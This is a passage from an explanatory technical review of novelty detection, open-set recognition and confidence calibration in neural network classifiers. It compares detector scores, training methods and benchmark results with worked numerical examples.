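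The PASCAL results are direct evidence of the problem. In the novel images that looked least novel, positive presence features contributed more to the logit than they did in an average known image. A familiar object elsewhere in the picture can also make a novel image look familiar, since it supplies all the familiar features while the novel object goes undetected. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

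If shared features cause these errors, networks should assign novel objects to particular classes. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows other systems labeling a goat "cow" and a bed "sofa". Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, found a similar pattern in images of Baltic Sea plankton. Their classifier was more than 90 percent confident about 28 percent of the images from unknown categories, and it consistently assigned certain unknown categories to specific known groups. A biologist who used its counts might report a bloom of a species that had not increased.

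Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, call this confident confusion of similar categories the familiarity trap. They measured how it depends on similarity using 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained networks on 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species, then grouped the remaining species by how many levels up the biological classification each first shares a group with a known species. A novel bird one level away is in the same genus as a known bird, one four levels away is in a different order, and a species seven levels away is a plant or a fungus. The researchers trained every network from scratch because a pretrained one might already have learned from pictures of the "novel" species.

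Unseen species from a known genus were the hardest to detect. Using the largest logit as the score gave an AUROC of 68.0 percent for these birds and 75.3 percent for these insects. Detection generally improved with taxonomic distance up to six levels, but worsened again for plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appeared in the background of the training photographs. If so, the network could have learned plant features even though plants were not a class, which would also fit the hypothesis.

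Lang and colleagues also tried to weaken the trap by discouraging the network from learning features that reveal a species' genus, family or order. For novel species in known genera, this raised the AUROC to 69.9 percent for birds and 76.6 percent for insects, but it made more distant species harder to detect. Encouraging those features instead gave nearly the same results, 69.3 and 76.6 percent. The small gains are therefore weak evidence that shared features cause the trap.

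*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) examines only novel images that received at least 90 percent confidence. It uses features from DINOv2, a large network trained on varied images without labels. A detector based on softmax confidence accepted 44 percent of these images in a test with birds and 87 percent in one with aircraft. With an older network, the aircraft figure was 48 percent, but this may be partly because the older system rejected so much. It accepted and correctly labeled only 10 percent of the known aircraft, compared with 50 percent for the newer one. The paper's own method checks whether the predicted class has training examples close enough to the image. It reduced the aircraft figure to 7 percent but also rejected 70 percent of the known aircraft.

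Familiar features do not have to be visible to a person. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker could easily raise a class's logit by making small changes to an image's pixels. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed this and found that lowering the logits to a similar extent was harder. Raising the logits of every image did little to hide the novel ones, because the known images' scores rose as well. The attack worked only when the attacker knew which images were novel and altered just those. The result fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it over other explanations, since small pixel changes also disrupt ordinary classification.

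### How much of the novelty remains in the features

Even when a low score is caused by missing familiar features, the network's features might contain signs of novelty that the score does not use. Garrepalli, who worked with Dietterich at Oregon State University, tested this in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (2022). He trained a separate classifier, which he called an oracle detector, to tell known from novel classes using only the network's features and labeled examples of both. If it succeeds, the features must contain information that separates the two. For comparison, he also applied the method to networks trained on the novel classes from the start.

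The table shows the AUROC for ordinary classifiers and for hybrid networks, which also learn to reconstruct the original image from its features.

| Data and network | Largest logit | Oracle detector | Oracle detector, network trained on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, hybrid | 78.7% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 71.7% | 80.3% | 82.2% |
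| CIFAR-100, hybrid | 72.4% | 82.8% | 85.7% |

Even in ordinary classifiers, the features contained considerably more information about novelty than the largest logit captured. This contradicts the strong claim that the features contain no information about novelty, but it is compatible with Dietterich and Guyer's claim about what lowers the score. Unlike any deployed system, the oracle learned from examples of the same novel classes on which Garrepalli tested it, so its success does not show that a detector could recognize the signs of novelty without such examples. Garrepalli suggests that the task gets harder as the number of known classes grows, because a novel object is then more likely to share features with one of them, and the shared features can outweigh whatever is new about it.

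The weights of the final layer may be one reason this information goes unused. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, point out that a feature useful for one class often has a weight close to zero for another. A novel object may activate such a feature in an unusual way, but the tiny weight removes nearly all of its effect on the logit. They call this the attenuation hypothesis. For one ImageNet class, they compared known images with the novel images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.96 and 8.14, although the features looked clearly different.

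Their detector compares an image with the average for its predicted class, using the features both before and after the weights are applied. To see what the unweighted features add, they tested simplified versions on a difficult set of novel images. They used a measure, with a maximum of 1, that combines correct classification of known images with rejection of novel ones. In an older network, adding the unweighted features raised the score from 0.365 to 0.690. In a newer network, the largest logit alone scored 0.706, the comparison with class averages scored 0.807 without the unweighted features, and adding them raised the score to 0.809. Most of the newer network's improvement therefore came from the comparison with class averages rather than from recovering suppressed features.

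Rabinowitz and colleagues also question how general the lower activations are. Some studies, including Dietterich and Guyer's, have found weaker features overall for novel images, while others have found stronger ones. Counts such as 10 against 6 may therefore depend on the network and the images.

In networks trained on a single kind of image, the signs of novelty can be faint. *Beyond the Class Subspace* measured how much of each image's features lay outside the few directions that separate the classes. The average was higher for novel images in 38 of 40 tests, but ordinary training had suppressed the directions outside that set for known and novel images alike. When the networks were also trained to imitate DINOv2 features unrelated to the class labels, the share of images from other domains that passed as known fell by 11 to 13 percentage points for three detectors that use distances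 between features. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found, conversely, that forcing each class into a tighter cluster made detection worse. Both studies changed the features deliberately, so they are better evidence than a correlation that lost features cause missed novelty.

Dietterich and Guyer conclude that detecting familiarity "appears to be an inherent consequence" of learning from data that lacks the novel classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment by Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper, who raised kittens surrounded only by vertical or only by horizontal lines. The kittens later behaved as if they were almost blind to lines in the other direction. As a possible solution, Dietterich and Guyer propose a general detector for interesting image content. If it found such content in a region that activated few learned features, the region might contain a novel object. Language models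 also have an internal familiarity signal, which *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studies for people's names.

Training on more varied images can help with some novel inputs but doesn't solve the problem. Yang, Kar and colleagues built a detector on DINOv2's features without retraining them on the narrower task. It accepted only 0.9 percent of images from other domains as familiar, so it would rarely mistake a handwritten digit for an X-ray. But it accepted 79.7 percent of images from new classes within the same domain, a group that would include X-rays of an unfamiliar disease.

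## How well novelty detectors work, and the case that they ask the wrong question

Novelty detectors compare a score with a threshold, and they differ mainly in how they compute the score. Engineers can set the threshold using only the scores of known images.

### Scores from a trained classifier

The simplest score is the softmax confidence itself, usually called the maximum softmax probability. Li and colleagues credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with proposing it as a baseline in 2016, and it still competes well with more elaborate scores. The maximum logit, which Dietterich and Guyer used, keeps the overall level that softmax discards. So does the energy score, which combines the evidence for all *K* classes:

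energy score = log [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)], with *k* = *K*

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 91% | 3 | 3.1 |
| 13, 10, 10 | 91% | 13 | 13.1 |
| −7, −10, −10 | 91% | −7 | −6.9 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 33% | 3 | 4.1 |

Softmax scores the first three rows alike, but the other two scores rate −7, −10, −10 as by far the most novel. In the last row, three classes fit equally well, just as "cat" and "dog" might both fit the picture of a cat and a dog on a sofa. A detector based on softmax could reject such a picture as novel, but the energy score goes up because there is evidence for every class.

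The Mahalanobis distance works with the features. Engineers compute the average features *μ*ₖ of each class and a matrix *Σ* that records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. For a new image with features *h*, the squared distance to the nearest class is:

*d*² = the smallest value, over all classes *k*, of (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)

A large distance suggests novelty. The matrix gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that rarely varies. Suppose an image differs from the average dog by 0.5 in each of two unrelated features, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 0.1. The first feature adds 0.25 to the squared distance and the second adds 25.

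OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method for deep networks, combines distances with logits. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. Average the features of the correctly classified training images in each class.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances.
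3. For a new image, use the curves to judge whether it lies unusually far from the highest-scoring classes. Adjust the logits of those classes accordingly and compute an extra logit for "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the extra one.

The fox in the earlier example had a logit of 6 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". If OpenMax cut the "dog" logit to 1 and gave "unknown" a logit of 5, softmax would assign 96 percent to "unknown".

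Because OpenMax fits its curves only to the most distant training images, a single mislabeled image can distort them. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, avoid this by using every correctly classified training image. For each class they record the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each feature. When the network assigns a new image to a class, they add up how many standard deviations each feature lies from that class's mean, and divide the class's logit *z* by the total:

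*s* = |*h*₁ − *μ*₁| / *σ*₁ + |*h*₂ − *μ*₂| / *σ*₂ + … + |*h*ₙ − *μ*ₙ| / *σ*ₙ

GHOST score = *z* / *s*

Suppose a network has four features, and a dog and a fox both get a "dog" logit of 6. The dog's features lie 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations from the mean, so *s* is 3 and the score is 6/3 = 2. The fox's lie 3, 2, 4 and 3 away, so *s* is 12 and the score is 6/12 = 0.5. Features with almost no effect on the logit can therefore still help detect the fox. In one of the researchers' examples, a network mistook another kind of shark for a hammerhead, but the shark's features lay much further from the hammerhead averages than a real hammerhead's did.

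Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives the FPR@95, the share of novel images accepted as known, for one large network.

| Source of novel images | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other ImageNet categories, dissimilar | 65% | 63% | 58% |
| Other ImageNet categories, similar | 75% | 74% | 62% |
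| NINCO, chosen to exclude known objects | 65% | 62% | 47% |
| OpenImage-O, from a public image database | 52% | 49% | 26% |

GHOST was better on every set, but it still accepted most of the novel images from other ImageNet categories. It also spread wrongful rejections more evenly across classes. Any threshold that rejects novel images also rejects some known ones, and these can be concentrated in a few classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues set each detector to accept 10 percent of the NINCO images, then divided the spread in accuracy across classes by the average accuracy. The result was 0.21 for GHOST, 0.45 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.50 for the maximum logit. GHOST relies on each feature roughly following a bell curve within a class. It did worse on an older network where this was less often true, although that network was also a less accurate classifier.

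### Changing the training or the model

Outlier exposure adds a collection of novel images, the outliers, to the training data and trains the network to divide its confidence evenly on them. Hein and colleagues did something similar with noise. The training objective is:

*L* = average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over known images + *α* × average of ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *u*) over outliers

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's output for a known image with label *y*, *x*′ is an outlier, *u* is an even split among the known classes, and *α* sets the weight of the second term. The penalty ℓ is cross-entropy. For a known image, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For an outlier, it is the average of minus the logarithm of each label's probability. If the cat-and-dog classifier gives an airplane 98 percent for "dog", the penalty is 1.97. An even split lowers it to 0.69,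 the minimum.

The outliers should resemble whatever the system will meet in use, which nobody can fully know in advance. Engineers therefore use a large and varied collection as a stand-in, as *AP-OOD* (2026) explains, but some fields, such as detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound, have no such collection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, also concludes that detectors trained on labeled outliers tend to outperform the rest but need data with good coverage.

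Engineers can also train the network to put outliers in an added "unknown" class. Li and colleagues tried this with a small network that had two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used pictures of cups and skyscrapers as outliers. The network then classified bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups. It did not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

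Bisgin and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. In one test, the known classes were some of ImageNet's dog breeds, the training outliers were other breeds, and the unseen classes were other four-legged animals. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability. The test pictures in both columns were new, but the breeds in the first column had served as outliers in training.

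| Training | Outlier classes used in training | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| Added "unknown" class | 86.5% | 76.2% |
| Even split on outliers | 91.8% | 81.8% |

Adding a class for outliers greatly improved detection of the kinds of outlier used in training, but it didn't help with new kinds. Training the network to spread its probability evenly across the known classes when shown an outlier, which is the idea behind outlier exposure, worked somewhat better on new kinds. But the maximum logit of the standard network, which needs no outliers for training, had an AUROC of 85.2 percent on the unseen classes. Choosing a different score may therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of special training.

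Bisgin and colleagues warn against relying on AUROC, because it doesn't measure whether a system correctly labels the images it accepts and reveals little about performance at strict thresholds. In an easier test, with dogs as the known classes and objects such as vehicles and food as the unseen ones, the standard network's maximum logit had an AUROC of 96.9 percent and OpenMax had 92.0 percent. But when the researchers set the thresholds to accept only one unseen image in 1,000, OpenMax accepted and correctly labeled 27.9 percent of the known images, compared with 14.2 percent for the maximum logit.

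An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately and whose probabilities they average. The networks should agree on inputs like their training data and may disagree elsewhere. Researchers measure the disagreement with entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest for an even split:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

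If two networks both give "cat" and "dog" 50 percent each, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction. The disagreement is zero, which fits an ambiguous picture. If one network gives "dog" 98 percent and the other gives "cat" 98 percent, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.14 bits. The 0.86-bit difference is their disagreement, a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

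Networks trained on the same data can also agree where they have no data. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, trained 50 networks to tell three species of iris apart by their measurements, then tested them on a point far from all the data and about equally distant from the three species. The networks were less certain there, but they still favored two of the three species.

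A density model learns, without labels, how common different kinds of input are in the training data, written *p*(*x*). A detector can then reject inputs with a low *p*(*x*). This seems closer to what a user wants to know, since it concerns the input itself rather than the choice among known classes.

### Results on larger problems

Methods that do well on small images of a few classes may not do well on large, varied collections. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compares three ways of training a network. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 93.4 to 98.6 percent when CIFAR-10 was the known data and six unrelated sets of images were the novel data. In larger tests, which used ImageNet and detailed collections of birds, cars and aircraft, standard training with the maximum logit had an overall AUROC of 82.7 percent.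 Outlier exposure lowered it to 78.9 percent with photographs of places as outliers and to 71.5 percent with a broad collection of web images.

The paper attributes the good results on small problems largely to the training outliers having features similar to those of the test images. It is much harder to find outliers that cover everything else for a network already trained on 1,000 varied classes. This fits Bisgin and colleagues' results with the added class. The larger tests also included some covariate shift, but outlier exposure did worse even when tested on new classes alone.

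Improving the classifier may be more effective. Vaze and colleagues argued in 2022 that a good ordinary classifier with a threshold on its logits is enough for open-set recognition, and Rabinowitz and colleagues agree that better classifiers have helped more than special training methods. Li and colleagues' results partly support this. Across 54 networks, those that classified ImageNet more accurately were generally better at detecting novel images. Above about 75 percent accuracy, however, networks with similar accuracy varied widely in how well they detected novel images, and the data used for their initial training mattered more.

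*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, which Vaze co-wrote, reports a positive relation between accuracy and detection on small datasets but a negative one on large datasets. That comparison covers only a few training methods, including outlier exposure, so it is weaker evidence than the 54 networks about what happens as classifiers improve in general. Neither result shows that higher accuracy itself improves detection. A network trained on more varied images may learn more features, which would help with both classification and detection.

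### Detectors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from captioned pictures to give a picture and a text describing it similar features. It can then classify pictures without further training. Engineers write a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model uses the picture's similarity to each text as the logit for that class. Because the classes are defined by text, engineers can also add labels for things the system should reject. One detector, NegLabel, adds about 10,000 such negative labels from WordNet, a database of English words.

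NegLabel with a large CLIP model has an average FPR@95 of 23.8 percent on the standard ImageNet benchmark, according to *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026). The rate ranges from 1.1 percent for photographs from the nature site iNaturalist to 40.5 percent for pictures of textures. NegLabel does far better here than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but much of its advantage disappears in other settings.

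*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on 17 sets of known classes. Every detector accepted more than 80 percent of the novel images in at least one setting. The table gives the FPR@95 of five scores computed with a smaller CLIP model. Each column heading names the set of known classes.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits |
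|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60.0% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Maximum logit | 72.7% | 61.5% | 23.5% |
| Energy score | 97.0% | 77.9% | 34.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.6% | 37.7% | 0.2% |
| NegLabel | 46.2% | 88.7% | 69.0% |

NegLabel is the best of the five detectors on ImageNet and the worst on the other two. The Mahalanobis distance does almost the reverse. An engineer who chose NegLabel for its ImageNet results and used it on handwritten digits would have accepted 69 percent of the novel images instead of almost none.

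De la Jara and colleagues trace these reversals to two kinds of evidence. The level is how strongly a picture matches its best label, and the sharpness is how far that match stands out from the average match:

level = max ℓₖ

sharpness = max ℓₖ − mean ℓₖ

Here ℓₖ is the picture's similarity to label *k*. Softmax removes the level, so its maximum reflects only sharpness. Sharpness works well on ImageNet, where a known picture tends to match one of 1,000 labels much better than the rest. Satellite images and line drawings match no label sharply even when they belong to a known class, so sharpness is little help in telling known from novel. In a test with 200 bird species, level separated known from novel pictures almost perfectly. The maximum logit accepted about 2 percent of the novel ones, compared with 23 percent for the maximum softmax probability.

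Unlike an ordinary classifier's outputs, CLIP's similarities are so close together that no single exponential dominates the sum in the energy score, and the score is roughly log *K* plus the average similarity. A picture's average similarity to all 1,000 labels is poor evidence that it belongs to one of them, which explains the 97 percent on ImageNet. NegLabel fails on CIFAR-100 and MNIST because its procedure chose nearly the same negative labels for every set of known classes, with an overlap of about 90 percent. Labels that work well for ImageNet are much less useful for digits.

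The choice of benchmark also affects the results. NegLabel's 46.2 percent comes from a newer ImageNet benchmark that separates novel images that resemble the known classes from those that don't. The difference from 23.8 percent is partly due to the smaller model, but the older benchmark also has problems. De la Jara and colleagues found a picture that appeared both in ImageNet and in a set of supposedly novel images.

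They convert the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among known images and use the lowest of the three, so a picture must look ordinary on all three measures to be accepted. Across five tests, this reduced the average FPR@95 of the maximum softmax probability from 42.6 to 30.5 percent. Replacing the level and sharpness with random numbers made detection worse, so the improvement did not come from stricter rules alone. On ImageNet, the best detector with this addition still accepted 42.3 percent of the novel images. Other researchers have begun to use larger models. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a detector that queries a multimodal language model about a picture over several rounds.

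### The argument that these methods answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that detectors based on ordinary classifiers don't measure what their users want to know, which is whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. They do not expect a better score to solve this problem. They start from the premise that training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else. Much of the evidence for the Familiarity Hypothesis supports this premise.

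They then argue that being far from the training features is different from being out-of-distribution. A network they trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified those with 95 percent accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7 percent for detecting the dogs, barely better than guessing.

Even when a network's features differ between familiar and novel images, a detector may give that difference too little weight. Li and colleagues tested this on four ImageNet networks by restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the combinations of features that worked best for a given set of novel images. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But for one network, the combinations that worked best for new ImageNet categories made detection worse for textures and iNaturalist photographs. An engineer would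 therefore need examples of the novel inputs to know which combinations to use.

Uncertainty about the label also differs from uncertainty about whether the input is novel. Scores based on logits separated ImageNet pictures that show more than one class from novel pictures with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. A novel picture can also get a confident label. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three sets of novel images, the average FPR@95 was 66.5 percent for the maximum softmax probability and above 60 percent for the other logit scores.

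Li and colleagues found similar results for text. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, it accepted at least 95 percent of sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. This is weaker evidence of a failure, however, because the SNLI pairs use the same three labels. Only the inputs have shifted (a covariate shift), so a user might well want the model to answer.

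Finally, the argument holds that the usual repairs leave the mismatch in place. Combining feature distances with logits cannot help when a novel input matches a known one in both. Outlier exposure still gives the network only known classes to choose from. In a test on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most kinds of novel image but lowered accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by more than 10 points. Training the network to be unsure about a wide range of unusual pictures evidently also made it worse at recognizing familiar objects in unusual pictures, which gives the hospital with a new scanner a reason to avoid outlier exposure.

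Ensembles and similar methods measure epistemic uncertainty, in the sense of uncertainty about which network the training data supports. With enough data, that uncertainty vanishes, but novel inputs still exist, so even a perfect measure of it would not be a perfect novelty detector. Li and colleagues trained a final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated how uncertain its weights were. As they added training data, the weights became more certain and the detection of novel images got worse.

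Density models do look at the input itself, but Li and colleagues object that *p*(*x*) is only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is novel are proportional to:

*p*(*x* | novel) / *p*(*x* | known)

A density model trained on known inputs estimates only the denominator, so fitting those inputs better can make it worse at detecting novel ones. In the researchers' example, known inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve centered on 0, and novel inputs follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model that fits the known inputs perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score, although only 2 is likely to be novel. Its AUROC is about 86 percent. A model centered far to the left fits the known inputs terribly, but it reaches 92 percent because it ranks larger numbers as more novel.

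A density model may also measure a kind of rarity that is irrelevant. If the known data holds equal numbers of cats and dogs, but from 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A detector based on these frequencies would give every dog a higher novelty score than every cat. In experiments with real images, a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) trained on ImageNet did badly at flagging pictures of textures as unfamiliar, and could often reconstruct them accurately despite never having trained on them.

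### What an imperfect detector is worth

Li and colleagues' premises are well supported, but they don't show that such detectors are useless. Feature distance and label uncertainty are not the same as novelty, but both are higher on average for novel inputs, which is why GHOST could reach an AUROC of 91 percent on NINCO. The argument is more damaging the more features novel inputs share with known ones, as dogs do with cats.

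Broad pretraining also reduces the problem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. To measure how much it helps, they trained a linear classifier on the features of known and novel images, much like Garrepalli's oracle detector, and counted the gap between its AUROC and 100 percent as irreducible error. For new ImageNet categories, this error was still more than 5 percent with the largest DINOv2 model, and real detectors did considerably worse than the linear classifier. "Irreducible" may be too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and a different network could have different features.

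Some of the benefit of pretraining may come from making the test easier. A few of the best networks had already trained on a larger version of ImageNet that included the supposedly novel categories. That training helps a user who will meet those categories, but it makes the test scores weak evidence of how well the networks handle inputs that are entirely new to them.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues and calls the two sets of findings complementary. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 32.6 percent, well below chance. The test was at fault because its "novel" class, memos, had been part of the training data, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the networks without memos, the same detector reached 91.1 percent.

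With the test corrected, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 86 to 94 percent on four types of document that the networks had never seen. A classifier trained on labeled examples of both known and novel documents reached 96 to 99 percent. These results support both sides, because the gap that Li and colleagues describe is there, but a simple detector still picked up most of the difference between a new type of document and the known ones.

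Whether that is good enough depends partly on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, of which 10 are novel, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 60 percent. The detector wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 known inputs, or about 50. It flags 4 of the 10 novel inputs and misses the other 6, so only about 7 percent of its flags are correct.

Such a detector could still save work. A person who checked all 54 flagged inputs would find 4 novel ones, compared with an average of about 0.5 in 54 inputs picked at random. But the detector helps much less when a system acts on every input the detector accepts, because the share of novel inputs falls only from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent.

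A better score would mean catching more novel inputs at this threshold, but it would not reduce the false alarms. With an FPR@95 of 26 percent, GHOST's best result in the table above, the system would catch about 7 of the 10 novel inputs instead of 4, but it would still flag about 50 known ones. To halve the false alarms, engineers would have to set the threshold to accept 97.5 percent of known inputs, which would usually let more novel inputs through as well. The detector with an FPR@95 of 60 percent looks much better when novel inputs are common, as they were in BugID's stream samples. If 100 of the 1,000 inputs were novel, it would give 40 correct flags and 45 false alarms, so nearly half the flags would be right.

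## What calibration promises and why it weakens when conditions change

Calibration corrects a classifier's confidence to match how often its labels are right, whereas a novelty detector adds a separate check. If that match held for every kind of input, the classifier would give the airplane a confidence near zero, and a simple threshold would be enough to reject it.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as:

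P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

*Ŷ* is the label the network predicts, *Y* is the correct label and *P̂* is the network's confidence. The same definition applies to a language model's answers, and in both cases it refers to one particular source of inputs.

### Measuring calibration and correcting it

A finite test set has too few predictions at each exact confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 90 to 100 percent. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

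ECE = sum over all bins *m* of (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, and *n* is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 95 percent and are right 90 percent of the time, while the other 400 average 65 percent and are right 75 percent of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percent.

A low ECE does not mean that a classifier is useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier would be perfectly calibrated if it always reported how common each class is. If 70 percent of the pictures show dogs, a classifier that answers "dog" with 70 percent confidence every time has an ECE of zero without analyzing any of them.

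Guo and colleagues found that the accurate networks of their time were badly overconfident. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 16.5 percent. Their explanation is that after a network labels almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident. In one case, this late phase of training reduced the error rate on test images from 29 to 27 percent but made the probabilities worse.

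Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number, *T*, which divides every logit before softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / [exp(*z*₁ / *T*) + … + exp(*z*_K / *T*)], for *K* classes

Logits of 3, 0 and 0 give 91 percent confidence when *T* is 1 and 69 percent when *T* is 2. Engineers run the trained network on held-out labeled images and choose the *T* that gives the lowest average cross-entropy. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy do not change.

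This reduced the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent, and that of a 152-layer ImageNet network from 5.5 to 1.9 percent. A more flexible method with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.5 percent, because it overfitted the held-out images. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test images come from the same distribution. Standard conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one, makes a similar assumption.

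### How an average hides novel inputs

Suppose a classifier receives 990 known inputs and 10 novel ones, and labels them all with 95 percent confidence.

| Inputs | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 990 | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Novel | 10 | 95% | 0% | 95 points |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 94.05% | 0.95 points |

All the predictions fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.95 percent, lower than the ImageNet network's after temperature scaling. An engineer would probably be satisfied with that score, although the classifier is confidently wrong about every novel input. A test set drawn only from known inputs would give an ECE of zero.

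Fitting the temperature to all 1,000 inputs would not help much. It would remove the average gap by lowering confidence to about 94 percent, but the model would still be as confident on novel inputs as on known ones. The airplane in the first example had logits of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". A temperature of 2 reduces the model's confidence from 98 to 88 percent, but it does the same for a real dog with those logits.

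No temperature setting can calibrate a classifier on a set of inputs that all fall outside its classes. Every label it could choose would be wrong, so its confidence would have to be zero, but softmax confidence cannot fall below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. For a cat-and-dog classifier, that minimum is 50 percent.

### The first large tests

Ovadia and colleagues tested how well several methods stay calibrated as inputs become less like the training data. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. The corruption changed the pictures but not their correct labels, so this was covariate shift.

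They compared standard training and temperature scaling with several methods that need more computation. Dropout switches off random parts of the network on each of many passes and averages the predictions. Each ensemble contained ten networks. The table gives the ECE across the corrupted test sets. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the sets met or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
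|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Calibration worsened as the corruption grew more intense, whichever method the researchers used. Temperature scaling worked well for small shifts, but its error rose sharply for large ones. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage probably doesn't come from size alone.

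The ranking differed for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. When the researchers replaced some of its input categories at random, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 percent. The ensemble, at 10.0 percent, was no better calibrated than the standard network, although it predicted clicks more accurately.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested novel inputs. After training only on digits, most methods labeled letters as digits with high confidence. In another test, the researchers trained classifiers on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria, then tested them with sequences from 60 unseen classes mixed in. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65 percent of the predictions made with at least 90 percent confidence were right.

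*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models and found that the newer designs largely lacked the overconfidence Guo and colleagues described. Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, were accurate and well calibrated, and their calibration declined more slowly when pictures were corrupted. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on familiar pictures but better on shifted ones.

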